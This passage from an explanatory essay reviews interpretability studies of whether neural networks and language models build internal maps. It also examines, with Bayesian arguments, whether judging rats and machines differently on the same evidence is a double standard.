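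The dispute matters less under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, which requires only that the network represent the current state. If local rules produce the right board in every position, later stages of the network can use that board regardless of how it was computed. If the rules cover only familiar positions, the network should fail after unusual moves. Vafa and colleagues found this failure in a transformer trained on championship games, but almost none of it in one trained on artificial games. The best-known probing and editing experiments also used a network trained on artificial games, so the internal and behavioural evidence conflict less than they appear to.

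### Two ways of learning a grid

The Othello comparison and the Manhattan taxi routes both suggest that the training data affect whether a network learns a map. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* and looked inside the networks. They trained three versions of GPT-2 small, a transformer with 124 million adjustable numbers, on walks around 4-by-4 grids of places. The places in each grid had new two-letter names, so a network had to work out each layout from the walk it was given.

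- The foraging network learned to predict the next step of random walks with 120 steps.
- The shortest-path network read a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once, and learned to produce a shortest route between two of them.
- The hybrid network started as a copy of the shortest-path network. It then trained further on the same task with random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

The shortest-path network was perfect on its own task but failed completely when the walk had a different length. The hybrid's accuracy stayed above 97 per cent for walks of 10 to 50 steps but fell to 42 per cent on 5-by-5 grids. The foraging network predicted valid next steps with 98.3 per cent accuracy on these larger grids. Predicting a valid step is easier than finding a shortest route, so these two figures are not directly comparable.

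The foraging network's accuracy was 100 per cent after walks of two or three steps, fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96 per cent beyond 30. After a short walk, the network strongly favoured going back the way it had come, which is always a legal move. It could therefore get a perfect score without any map, so testing only very short walks would not have shown whether it had one.

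A linear probe could read a place's coordinates from the foraging network's activity. Its R² was 0.15 at the first of the network's 12 layers (successive stages of computation) and reached 0.93 at the eighth. The directions in the activity that represented east–west and north–south were almost exactly at right angles.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested at which layer the network stopped needing the original directions. They used walks that form loops, such as north, west, south and east, and the network had to name the place where each walk began. They set the activity for every direction word except the last to zero, at the input to one layer at a time. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, doing this at the early layers reduced accuracy almost to zero. From the eighth layer onwards it made no difference, so by then the network had moved the necessary route information to other parts of its activity.

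The network relied on a shortcut to complete two-step loops. From the second layer onwards, it could complete them without the earlier direction words, apparently because several parts of the first layer retrieved the place the network had just left. The researchers also copied the first layer's output for a direction word from one walk into another. In 97.4 per cent of trials, the network then moved in the copied direction from its current place in the second walk. This is a good causal edit because it produced a specific, predicted change in an unrelated walk.

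When the researchers removed the direction words from the walks given to the other two networks, accuracy recovered gradually from layer to layer, with no sudden jump. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that the foraging network builds a map, while the other two follow a path-dependent procedure, working out positions from the directions each time. The hybrid had learned to handle more varied walks but depended on the directions in the same way.

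There is good evidence that the foraging network gathers its information into a compact form, but it is less clear that the other two networks have no model. A planner that stores separate links and combines them only when it receives a goal would also depend on the direction words until late in its calculation, because those words specify how the places connect. The researchers also used loops for one network and shortest routes for the others, and reported coordinate probe results only for the foraging network. The shortest-path network's collapse on walks of a new length is better evidence against a general model than its dependence on direction words is.

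Even for the foraging network, no experiment moved a place on the map to test whether the network's next step changed to match. Removing the directions at the eighth layer shows that the information has moved elsewhere, but not that it has moved into the coordinates the probe reads.

### Do the agent's moves fit its map?

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the question of use in a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to reach a goal in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with walls that turned some into mazes. It received the whole grid as text and wrote out its reasoning before choosing each move.

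The researchers trained probes to read from the model's activity whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. At best, a small neural network used as a probe classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe on the same grids. The resulting maps were blurred, with the best guess for the agent or the goal less than two squares off on average and the walls poorly recovered. Since the full grid was in the prompt, these maps show how much of the text the model carried forward and don't test its memory of a grid that is no longer in the prompt.

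Arghal and colleagues then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. If the map guides the agent, errors in the map should lead to corresponding errors in the route. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were best on the decoded map, and 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that inaccurate maps explain a substantial share of the mistakes.

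This is an ingenious test, but the figures need a baseline. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a random move would fit an arbitrary map up to half the time. In the most maze-like grids, where usually only one move is right, the decoded map accounted for just 37 per cent of the mistakes. On average, 87 per cent of the agent's moves fitted the real grid, somewhat more than fitted the decoded maps. When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps fitted better than the real grid, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to fit one of them.

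An attraction to keys, rather than an error in the map, may explain at least some of the agent's mistakes. In one version, the grid contained a key that opened nothing, and the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of trials. Three-quarters of its wrong moves in that version were towards the key.

To test whether the map the probes read affected the agent's moves, Arghal and colleagues ran the model on a second grid, with the agent or the goal in a different place, and copied activity from that run into the first. Copying a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they copied all the layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or at the word just before the answer. Copying every layer at the grid's description is nearly the same as showing the model a different grid, so this doesn't establish that the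 map affected the moves. Arghal and colleagues accept that the question of a causal link is still open.

The researchers also used a probe to predict the agent's future moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, while the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent. A probe applied at the wrong moment could therefore miss a map. The probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Routes contain many straight stretches, so guessing the same move five times would have been a fairer comparison.

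### Reading a plan

The strongest evidence that an agent trained without a model can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can get a box permanently stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that performs several rounds of computation before each move. They used probes on the network's activity to predict, for each square, the side from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. Together, these predictions formed routes across the board before the agent had moved, and the routes improved when the network had extra rounds of computation. When the researchers changed the activity to represent a different route, the agent usually followed it.

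These edits link something readable in the network to a specific choice, which Arghal and colleagues' edits could not do. However, the probes read a plan for the current puzzle, not a record of what each action does. To produce good plans, the network needs some information about how boxes move, but that information could take many forms.

Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, found possible signs of planning in an agent that searched for food and water in a 96-by-96-square arena while avoiding predators. The agent could see only its surroundings, and each time it died, it started again in a new arena. It made exploratory loops at first, then moved mainly between food patches it had already found, preferring those it had visited recently and those that had yielded more food. A decoder could use the agent's internal activity to predict its position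 at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They call this a strong indicator of planning, since nothing in the training objective required the agent to plan.

Predicting the agent's future position from its internal activity is weaker evidence than the Sokoban result. An agent with regular habits is also predictable, and someone who knew that the delivery robot always goes east could say where it would be in 50 steps. A useful control would be to predict the agent's future position from its current position, direction and recent path alone, then check how much adding its internal activity improves the prediction. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe no causal edit. They note that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether an agent plans its way to food or instead decides step by step or follows a simple rule. Predicting its position accurately doesn't settle this either.

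### Links or coordinates

The planner in the three-route maze combines its stored links when it has to choose, whereas the successor learner combines them in advance. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied a similar difference in language models, using relationships between people and things instead of places. They gave 11 open-weight models two facts, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relationships that followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

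A model produces a column of activity for each word it processes, with one entry per layer. Information about earlier words reaches later ones only through these columns. Qin and colleagues combined columns from different prompts into what they call a mosaic, then asked questions while holding the mosaic fixed.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the column for the first "Beth" in Alice's family with the column for "Eve" from a prompt in which Daisy has daughter Eve and Eve has daughter Fiona. If Eve's column labelled her as Daisy's daughter, the model should have named Daisy as her mother. Instead, it treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family, so the column seemed to combine a name with a position in an abstract structure. Further edits supported this. The researchers took two columns for the same name in different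 positions and subtracted one from the other, which gave a vector that could make two other people swap places.

To find out whether the models combine relationships in advance, Qin and colleagues compared these two prompts:

- Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.
- Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol.

Both prompts have the same second sentence, but Carol is Alice's granddaughter in the first prompt and her sister in the second. The researchers copied the columns for the second sentence, except its opening "Beth", from the second prompt into the first. If a model had already worked out Carol's place in the family, it should now answer that she is Alice's sister. If it had stored only the link from Beth to Carol, it should combine this with the first prompt's link from Alice to Beth and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The models mostly answered as if they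 had stored only the links, although in some cases, especially with family trees, they shifted towards the other answer.

Qin and colleagues also located a small set of stored associations that the models used to get from a name to a position and back. By changing some of these, they could insert a false fact that worked in only one direction. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother, and no single family tree could contain both answers.

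These edits changed answers in the specific ways the researchers had predicted, and similar results held across most of the models and types of relationship. This is good evidence that the models use a stored structure to answer the kind of question tested. Storing links would also suit a system that has to find detours, because a closed door would change only one link. But the structures had just three members, and answering a question about a family is not the same as choosing actions in a building. Qin and colleagues also suggest that a model may reorganise its map during long reasoning.

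### Internal evidence depends on behaviour too

A failed search inside a network, like a failed behavioural test, doesn't prove that the network lacks a world model. If Arghal and colleagues had used only a linear probe on activity recorded after the model had reasoned, they might have concluded that it had hardly any map. A failed probe may mean that the information is absent, or that the researcher looked in the wrong layer, at the wrong moment or with too simple a function. Anyone who uses internal evidence to claim that a network has no world model therefore needs a positive control, such as a similar network known to contain the information.

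To interpret a successful probe, researchers also need to see what happens under changed conditions. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that has learned from texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One unit affects whether the model chooses a masculine word, but a researcher can't tell from those texts whether the unit stands for "doctor" or "male". To find out, the researcher has to try sentences about women who are doctors. Similarly, in the delivery robot's building, a red light is on whenever the fire door is locked, so a unit that seems to record the lock might only record the light. A changed-environment test in which the light is disconnected would show which one the unit records.

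Causal edits depend on behaviour even more directly, since the result of an edit is a change in what the network does. Outside researchers can't use either method on many of the most capable systems. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that internal analysis is impossible when a company doesn't release a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders can then study only the model's behaviour, and conclusions about smaller open models may not apply to larger closed ones.

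Researchers with access to the network could run the blocked-route test inside it. In the three-route maze, they would leave every door open and edit only the agent's record of where the door at J leads. If the agent uses that record to plan, it should take the long route from the start, even though it has never met a closed door. If they edit the record of the door between A and J instead, it should take the middle route. None of the edits described here did quite this. The Sokoban edits changed a plan but not the links it was based on, and Qin and colleagues changed stored relationships in models that were answering questions rather than navigating.

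## The double-standard objection

Many people who would credit a rat with a map for making a detour would not credit a neural network that made the same one. The double-standard objection is the charge that they accept a kind of evidence for one kind of system and refuse it for another, without a relevant difference between the two. At least four separate complaints go by that name:

- A detour earns a rat a map but not a machine. The complaint is strongest when both agents had the same training, met the same hidden door and made the same first choice, and the only difference anyone mentions is that one of them is an animal.
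- Researchers are more lenient with machines than with people. They excuse a machine's failures, or give it an easier version of the test and then call its success human-like.
- Researchers accept a machine's failure as proof that it has no model, but refuse to count its success as evidence that it has one.
- People infer hidden maps from behaviour, yet insist that behaviour can never be evidence about other hidden states, such as consciousness.

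Someone who holds rats and machines to different standards can correct this by demanding more evidence from rats instead of crediting machines with a world model. There is still little evidence that rats choose their detours by consulting a map, so anyone who treats one detour as proof that they do has probably set too low a standard for both rats and machines.

### One rule for every subject

Palminteri and Wu, the cognitive scientists who replied to Block's thought experiment about a conversation machine, propose a single rule for inferring hidden states, which they call the behavioural inference principle. It allows us to attribute a hidden state to a system if doing so helps to explain and predict what the system does. They are writing about consciousness rather than world models, and they think that current language models are very probably not conscious.

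Proponents of the double-standard objection deny that researchers must find the computations that make people conscious in a machine before it can count as conscious, though they accept that finding them could be enough. Psychologists inferred the proposed computations from what people did and said, not by observing them directly in the brain, so it would be odd to forbid the same kind of inference in machines.

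On this view consciousness is a latent variable, which scientists cannot observe but postulate to explain what they can observe. Physics and biology have many others, and Gilestro mentions electrons, genes and dark matter in *The Mimicry Trap*, a preprint about how people judge intelligence. He argues that each is justified because it has consequences beyond the one fact it was introduced to explain. For example, dark matter also bends light. A map in a rat or a robot can meet this requirement too, because it predicts the agent's first new route, its response to rewired corridors and the effect of editing its record of a door.

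Palminteri and Wu write their rule as Bayes' theorem:

P(C | B) = P(B | C) × P(C) / P(B)

Here C is the hypothesis that the system has the hidden state, and B is the behaviour. P(C) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone sees the behaviour. P(B | C) is the probability of the behaviour if the hypothesis is true, and P(B) is the probability of the behaviour whether or not the hypothesis is true.

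They put the prior for consciousness at effectively 1 for other people, very high for other primates, and lower for octopuses and insects. They put it low for language models because these systems are physically very unlike us and nobody knows of any artificial system that is conscious.

Fluent conversation used to come only from conscious beings, so it looked like excellent evidence of consciousness. It is much weaker evidence now that programs trained on human text converse fluently, because this raises the probability of fluent conversation without consciousness, which is one part of P(B). Palminteri and Wu therefore want tests designed to pick out particular computations, rather than tests of whether a machine sounds like a person.

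Palminteri and Wu (2026) note in *Supplementary Discussion* that people have always judged one another to be conscious without knowing anything about the computations involved. If you bump into someone in a shopping mall and they tell you to look where you're going, you conclude that they are aware of you, but if there is no reaction at all, you conclude that it's a mannequin. Palminteri and Wu call this highly relevant to whether we should hold machines to a different standard. It is a reason not to demand a known mechanism from machines alone. But they don't claim that the same behaviour always justifies the same conclusion, and they say that the burden of evidence for language models is very high.

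### Two verdicts from the same detour

The same rule can lead to different conclusions about a rat and a network. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a detour is six times as probable from an agent with a map as from one without. To update on seeing the detour, we convert the prior probability to odds and multiply by 6. An observer who thinks a rat is as likely as not to have a map starts at odds of 1 to 1 and moves to 6 to 1, or 86 per cent. If the same observer gives a particular network only a 5 per cent chance of having one, the odds start at 1 to 19 and move to 6 to 19, or 24 per cent. The observer now believes that the rat probably has a map and the network probably doesn't, although both made the same detour and the odds were multiplied by 6 in both cases.

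So a difference in verdicts is not enough to establish a double standard. What happens as evidence accumulates also matters. The following table assumes that each further test has the same likelihood ratio of 6 and differs enough from the last to be independent of it.

| Successful detours | Confidence, starting at 0.5 | Confidence, starting at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
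| 2 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.92 |

After three successes, the two verdicts nearly agree. An observer who started at 5 per cent and is still at 24 per cent after three such tests has stopped applying the rule. Because multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, an observer who started at zero will stay there whatever the network does.

### From consciousness to maps

Palminteri and Wu's form of inference works just as well for world models, but their reason for giving machines a low prior does not apply to them. Nobody knows of a conscious machine, whereas many machines certainly have world models, because their designers built them in. Being a machine is therefore a poor reason to set an agent's prior at 5 per cent. A better reason would concern the particular agent, for instance that it is a small network trained in a single maze with every door open, where learning where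 the corridors lead would have done little to improve its performance.

Maps are also much easier to test for than consciousness. Researchers can run agents of known design through the same maze and estimate, at least roughly, both probabilities in the likelihood ratio. They can't do this for consciousness because no machine is agreed to be conscious, so there is no positive control. Palminteri and Wu acknowledge that researchers disagree about which computations produce consciousness, and even about whether it is a single thing.

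Accepting the inference for maps therefore doesn't commit anyone to accepting it for consciousness. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line in *Deflating Deflationism*. They think everyday practice gives us some basis for saying that a language model knows or believes something, though further evidence can defeat it. They consider these states metaphysically undemanding, meaning that having them doesn't require anything as contentious as subjective experience. They ask for much more caution about consciousness. Having a map is, if anything, less demanding than having a belief.

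But anyone who infers maps from detours can't use the popular argument that consciousness is hidden and behaviour is never evidence about hidden things. They have to say what is special about consciousness. They could say that it has no effect on behaviour, a position philosophers call epiphenomenalism. If behaviour would be the same with or without consciousness, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and no behavioural test could help. This position is consistent, but it applies to people too. What your friends say and do would no longer be evidence that they are conscious, and you would have to rely on their general similarity to you. Anyone who thinks consciousness does affect behaviour has to allow that some behaviour would be evidence for it, though the evidence may be weak and its strength very hard to estimate.

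### What the inference assumes about the subject

In a 2025 conference paper, *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly attack an early version of Palminteri and Wu's argument. They argue that behaviour identifies a mental state only if we already know a good deal about the subject. To infer a mental state from an agent's response to a closed door, for example, we need to know that the agent would not have responded that way unless it had been in that state. We can assume this fairly often with people, because human minds work in broadly similar ways and none of them is a giant table of inputs and outputs, but a computer program could produce the same response by any means. Vorobeva and colleagues conclude that researchers should first specify the causal structure that makes up a mental state, and then look for that structure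 inside the machine.

They also deny that Bayes' theorem helps, since it cannot turn an insufficient reason into a sufficient one. This is true if "sufficient" means enough to settle the matter, but Palminteri and Wu claim only that behaviour makes a hypothesis more probable. Their calculation also includes assumptions about the subject, which affect how probable the behaviour would be without the hidden state. For a completely arbitrary program, that probability could be anything up to 1. In the earlier example, allowing for a reactive policy that could see the block raised this probability and so cut the likelihood ratio from 6 to 1.9.

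The criticism is right that we need assumptions about the subject, but we know more about machines than it implies. Researchers rarely test an arbitrary program. They usually know how large a network is and how it was trained, which rules out some mechanisms. Gilestro gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that takes up about 140 gigabytes and was trained on at least 4 terabytes of text. It is too small to be a table of all that text, although it could still have memorised particular passages.

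Vorobeva and colleagues hold rats and machines to the same standard, because they think behaviour alone can't identify an internal property in any non-human subject. If they are right, we can't conclude that either a rat or a network has an internal map until someone looks inside it.

### When only failures count

Psychologists distinguish what a subject can do under ideal conditions (competence) from what it does in a test (performance). When they study people, they use this distinction to explain away both successes and failures. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers who study language models use it almost entirely to explain away successes. They suspect the motive is a reasonable wish to avoid crediting a system with abilities it doesn't have.

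People do sometimes credit machines with more understanding than they have. In the 1960s people talked to ELIZA, a very simple program, as if it were a therapist. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, gives a more recent example. A widely shared video showed a network learning to play Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and the commentary said that the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel is the best tactic. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied that it had learned no such thing, because systems of this kind did badly when someone changed the game slightly. The network had learned responses to particular situations that looked like insight, much as the cached-value learner's detour in the lobby looked like the use of a map.

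Some people respond to this danger by counting a machine's failures and ignoring its successes. Rushing points out that this is incoherent. In the earlier example, agents make the detour with probability 0.9 if they have a map and 0.15 if they don't. An observer who starts with 0.5 confidence that an agent has a map should therefore expect a detour with probability 0.525. A detour should raise the observer's confidence to 0.86, and a failure should lower it to 0.11. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures average 0.5, the observer's starting confidence. If the observer instead stays at 0.5 after a detour but still drops to 0.11 after a failure, the average is only 0.31. The observer then expects the test to lower their confidence on average, so they should have been less confident before it began.

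Success and failure don't have to count equally, though. Suppose a test is so easy that 99 per cent of agents with a map pass, and so do 90 per cent of agents without one. If an observer starts with 0.50 confidence that an agent has a map, a pass raises it only to 0.52, while a failure lowers it to 0.09. This asymmetry is coherent, but it requires the observer to expect a pass about 19 times in 20, so an observer who dismisses success as trivial can't also have thought it unlikely.

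Rushing's main target is a subtler rule that he finds in the work of several critics of language models. It says that behaviour is no evidence for an ability unless the system has some further feature that theory connects with the ability, such as a link between its words and the things they refer to. He proves that this rule has a strange consequence. For example, suppose theorists connect maps with a certain kind of memory, and an observer gives these probabilities that an agent has a map:

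| | Agent makes the detour | Agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has the memory | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Agent lacks the memory | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In both rows, a detour makes a map more probable. The rule requires that a detour make no difference when the observer doesn't know whether the agent has the memory. This is possible only if the memory is more common among agents that fail, so failing the test would be a sign that the agent had the feature that is supposed to make success possible. For example, if a quarter of the successful agents have the memory, 70 per cent of the failures must have it, which makes the probability of a map 0.45 in both groups.

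Rushing argues that a weaker rule, on which behaviour is only very slight evidence, either has the same consequence or requires us to think that sophisticated behaviour is common. The second option seems less of a problem than he suggests, because we can expect a sensible detour from a capable language model without expecting one from a rock. A cautious observer doesn't need either rule, because a low prior protects against over-attribution. One impressive performance then raises the probability but leaves it low, and several varied ones can change the observer's mind.

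The need for evidence from inside a system can also apply to both positive and negative claims. Rushing quotes a paper by Pavlick about using language models as models of the human mind. Pavlick concedes that asking for an analysis of a model's internal processing sets a higher bar than we set for people, and says that this is largely the point. But she holds negative claims to the same bar, and thinks researchers can't say whether the models' processing resembles ours until they know how the models work.

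### Fair tests for unlike subjects

The complaint that machines are judged on easier terms than people comes from a dispute about grammar. In 2023 Dentella and colleagues asked 80 people and three models of the GPT-3 generation whether individual sentences were grammatical. The models answered yes too often and tended to change their answers when asked again. Hu and colleagues then tested the models instead on pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical feature, checking which sentence the models gave a higher probability. The models did almost perfectly by this measure, and Hu and colleagues called the models' abilities human-like.

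Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, call this a double standard. People had to judge each sentence on its own, whereas the models only had to assign a higher probability to the better of two. People can't take the models' version of the test, because we can't read the probability of a sentence from someone's brain. The paper also looks for a cut-off in the models' probabilities that would separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For two of the models, the best cut-off classified 60 and 58 per cent of the sentences correctly, compared with 59 and 56 per cent when the models were asked directly whether each sentence was grammatical.

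Millière and Rathkopf take the opposite view of a related study. They argue that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its ability to talk about grammar as well as its grasp of grammar, and that comparing the probabilities the model assigns to sentences removes this extra demand. Leivada and colleagues answer that judging sentences is extremely easy for people, so it can hardly count as demanding. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a demand can be trivial for one kind of system and serious for another.

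On this last point Millière and Rathkopf seem right. A fair comparison doesn't require identical procedures, so researchers can fairly ask people but not rats to draw a plan of a maze. But a change of procedure should remove only the irrelevant obstacle, and comparing sentences in pairs also cancels out other influences on a sentence's probability, such as how common its words are, which a person judging a single sentence has to ignore without help. Leivada and colleagues suggest that the models may have given the grammatical sentences higher probability only because similar ones were more common in their training text. A crude program that only counts short sequences of words could serve as a negative control. If it did as well on the pairs as the models, the models' success would be no evidence that they had learned grammar.

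The models in this dispute are long out of date, but comparing models and people on fair terms is still a problem. Unequal terms can also favour people, as AutumnBench's scoring did.

### Which differences are relevant

The most obvious difference between a rat and a network is that the rat inherited a brain similar to ours from a common ancestor. A mechanism that we find in people is therefore more likely to exist in rats. Gilestro quotes the primatologist Frans de Waal, who thought it simplest to assume that related species acting similarly in similar circumstances have similar motives. Shared ancestry does justify a higher prior for rats, but only for the mechanism people actually use when they meet a blocked route. If people rely partly on a successor representation, as de Cothi and colleagues' experiment suggested, then ancestry is partly a reason to expect one in rats.

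Ancestry also matters less for animals more distantly related to us. Gilestro, whose laboratory studies insects, describes bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball instead of the one they had seen moved. A bee has about a million neurons, arranged very differently from ours. Anyone who counts this as evidence of flexible thinking is relying mostly on what the bees did, and needs a reason other than ancestry to ignore comparable behaviour in a machine.

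Brain recordings are another kind of relevant difference. The case for maps in rats includes place cells and replay as well as detours, so it is fair to be more confident about rats than about a network that nobody has examined. That advantage disappears once somebody examines the network. In Baumgartner and colleagues' foraging network, a probe could read positions on the grid very clearly. Someone who accepts place cells as evidence of a map but dismisses such a probe as mere correlation is applying a double standard, unless they can point to a flaw in the probe that the recordings don't share. Guest and Martin apply their objection consistently, since they also doubt that decoding positions from a rat's brain explains anything.

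A network's training data may include the test or a description of it. Unlike a rat, a language model could have learned that the long path is the right answer from Tolman and Honzik's paper, which was very likely in its training data. This makes success without a map more probable and so lowers the likelihood ratio. Bennett applied the same reasoning to animals, discounting many shortcuts because the animals might have travelled the route before. In both cases, researchers can address the problem by using a route that the agent can't have encountered.

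Gilestro distinguishes checks of this kind from a blanket dismissal of everything a network does as copied because it learned from a lot of text. He objects that people also learn from education and experience, and we don't ask mathematicians to prove that they never saw a similar problem. He cites a system that attempted 700 open problems from Paul Erdős's collection and found apparently new solutions to five, which mathematicians then checked. The system's developers had searched its reasoning for signs of unconscious copying, so they treated contamination as something to investigate. Extensive training can even raise the prior probability that a network has learned to plan. Practising in thousands of different mazes gives it more opportunity to pick up tricks, but also puts more pressure on it to learn to plan.

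Finally, researchers can examine the inside of a network far more easily than that of a living brain. This is a good reason to ask for internal evidence before making strong claims about a network, especially if someone could collect that evidence in an afternoon. But the lack of an inspection is not evidence that the network lacks a map, so it does not weaken the evidence from the network's detours.

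Knowing how a network was built can also bias people against it. Gilestro imagines that an existing language model arrives in a probe from another planet, with the same behaviour and internal representations but no record of how it was made. He expects many people would think it more intelligent than the same model built on Earth. He accepts that a system's history is evidence about how it works. That history should count to the extent that it rules mechanisms in or out, and the mere fact that we made the system doesn't do either.

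### Solving the problem in a non-human way

Millière and Rathkopf use the term mechanistic chauvinism for the assumption that any substantial difference from the human method shows that a machine lacks real competence, however well it performs. In their example, a network learns a general procedure for adding numbers that no person uses. They think this network can add if its procedure works for new numbers, but that a network relying on a huge table of memorised sums can't, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

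One reply is that human thought is the natural standard, because people are the only clear example of thinking that involves language and the models learned from what people wrote. Millière and Rathkopf agree that the search has to start with human abilities, but they want to use them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. If the definition of an ability includes a biological detail, it excludes machines regardless of what any experiment finds.

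Chauvinism about maps would mean denying that an agent has one because it stores its information in an unfamiliar format. For example, nobody should say that the agent that inverted its successor table before each choice lacked a map just because rats and people store theirs differently.

It isn't chauvinism to say that a cached-value learner has no map, however well it copes with closed doors, because the learner stores different information from a planner, not just the same information in a different form. Many disputes about chauvinism would go better if people first said whether they were discussing an ability, such as getting round closed doors, or a mechanism that might produce it.

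### The mimicry trap

Gilestro's "mimicry trap" is a broader version of the same complaint. Critics start by believing that a certain kind of being can't have some ability. When the being does something that we would accept as evidence of the ability in anyone else, they accept that it happened but keep their belief by calling it imitation, instinct or pattern-matching. Each step can be reasonable on its own, but the reasoning becomes a trap when no possible performance could change the critics' minds.

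One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in eighteenth-century Boston. Printers refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they did not believe she could have written them. Eighteen prominent citizens questioned her and then attested that she had. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Jefferson didn't say what she could have written to persuade him. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the reasoning, and that nothing at stake in debates about AI is comparable to the wrongs of slavery.

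He challenges sceptics about machines to say what would convince them. He asks them to describe a test that someone could run, to accept the same result as evidence in a person or an animal, and to commit to their answer before the evidence arrives. He thinks a sceptic who can do this is doing science, and he lists several respectable kinds of scepticism, including doubts about whether a language model's words connect with the world and whether benchmarks measure what they are meant to.

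This challenge is useful, but part of Gilestro's diagnosis doesn't fit maps very well. One of his seven warning signs is an objection to how a system works rather than to what it does. His suspicion of such objections makes sense because he is writing about intelligence, which he defines by performance. But the claim that an agent uses a map to choose its route is about how the agent works, so finding that the agent only looks up cached values is the right reason to reject that claim.

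"It only mimics planning" can therefore be a precise hypothesis. It might mean that the agent has learned a fixed response to a closed door, in which case changing how the corridors connect should make the agent fail where a planner would succeed. Gilestro's own test of a hidden posit is whether it changes what we should expect, so this kind of scepticism is legitimate by that test. The claim that the agent lacks a "real" map fails the test if the person making it accepts every prediction that follows from the agent having one.

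### Telling a justified difference from a double standard

Gilestro's three requirements, together with the calculations above, suggest some conditions for treating two agents differently:

1. The claim is the same for both. It is no use comparing a rat that acts as if it had a map with a network that has to be shown to use one.
2. The difference is a fact about these particular agents, and it changes either the prior or the likelihood ratio. Being a machine is too general to do this for maps, since some machines have them by design.
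3. The fact counts wherever it occurs. If earlier exposure to the answer weakens a network's success, it weakens a rat's as well.
4. Both success and failure can change the verdict, by amounts that are consistent with how likely each result seemed beforehand.
5. The observer says in advance which results would be enough, and would accept the same results from an animal or a person.

An observer might initially give a rat a 50 per cent chance of having a map and a network only 5 per cent, because the network trained in one maze with every door open. If the network then passes three independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a map, the observer should be 92 per cent confident that it has one. Demanding a further test that no rat has ever had to pass would then be a double standard. It would also be a double standard to dismiss a rat's sensible detour as a habit, then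 conclude that a language model has a map because it described the same detour.
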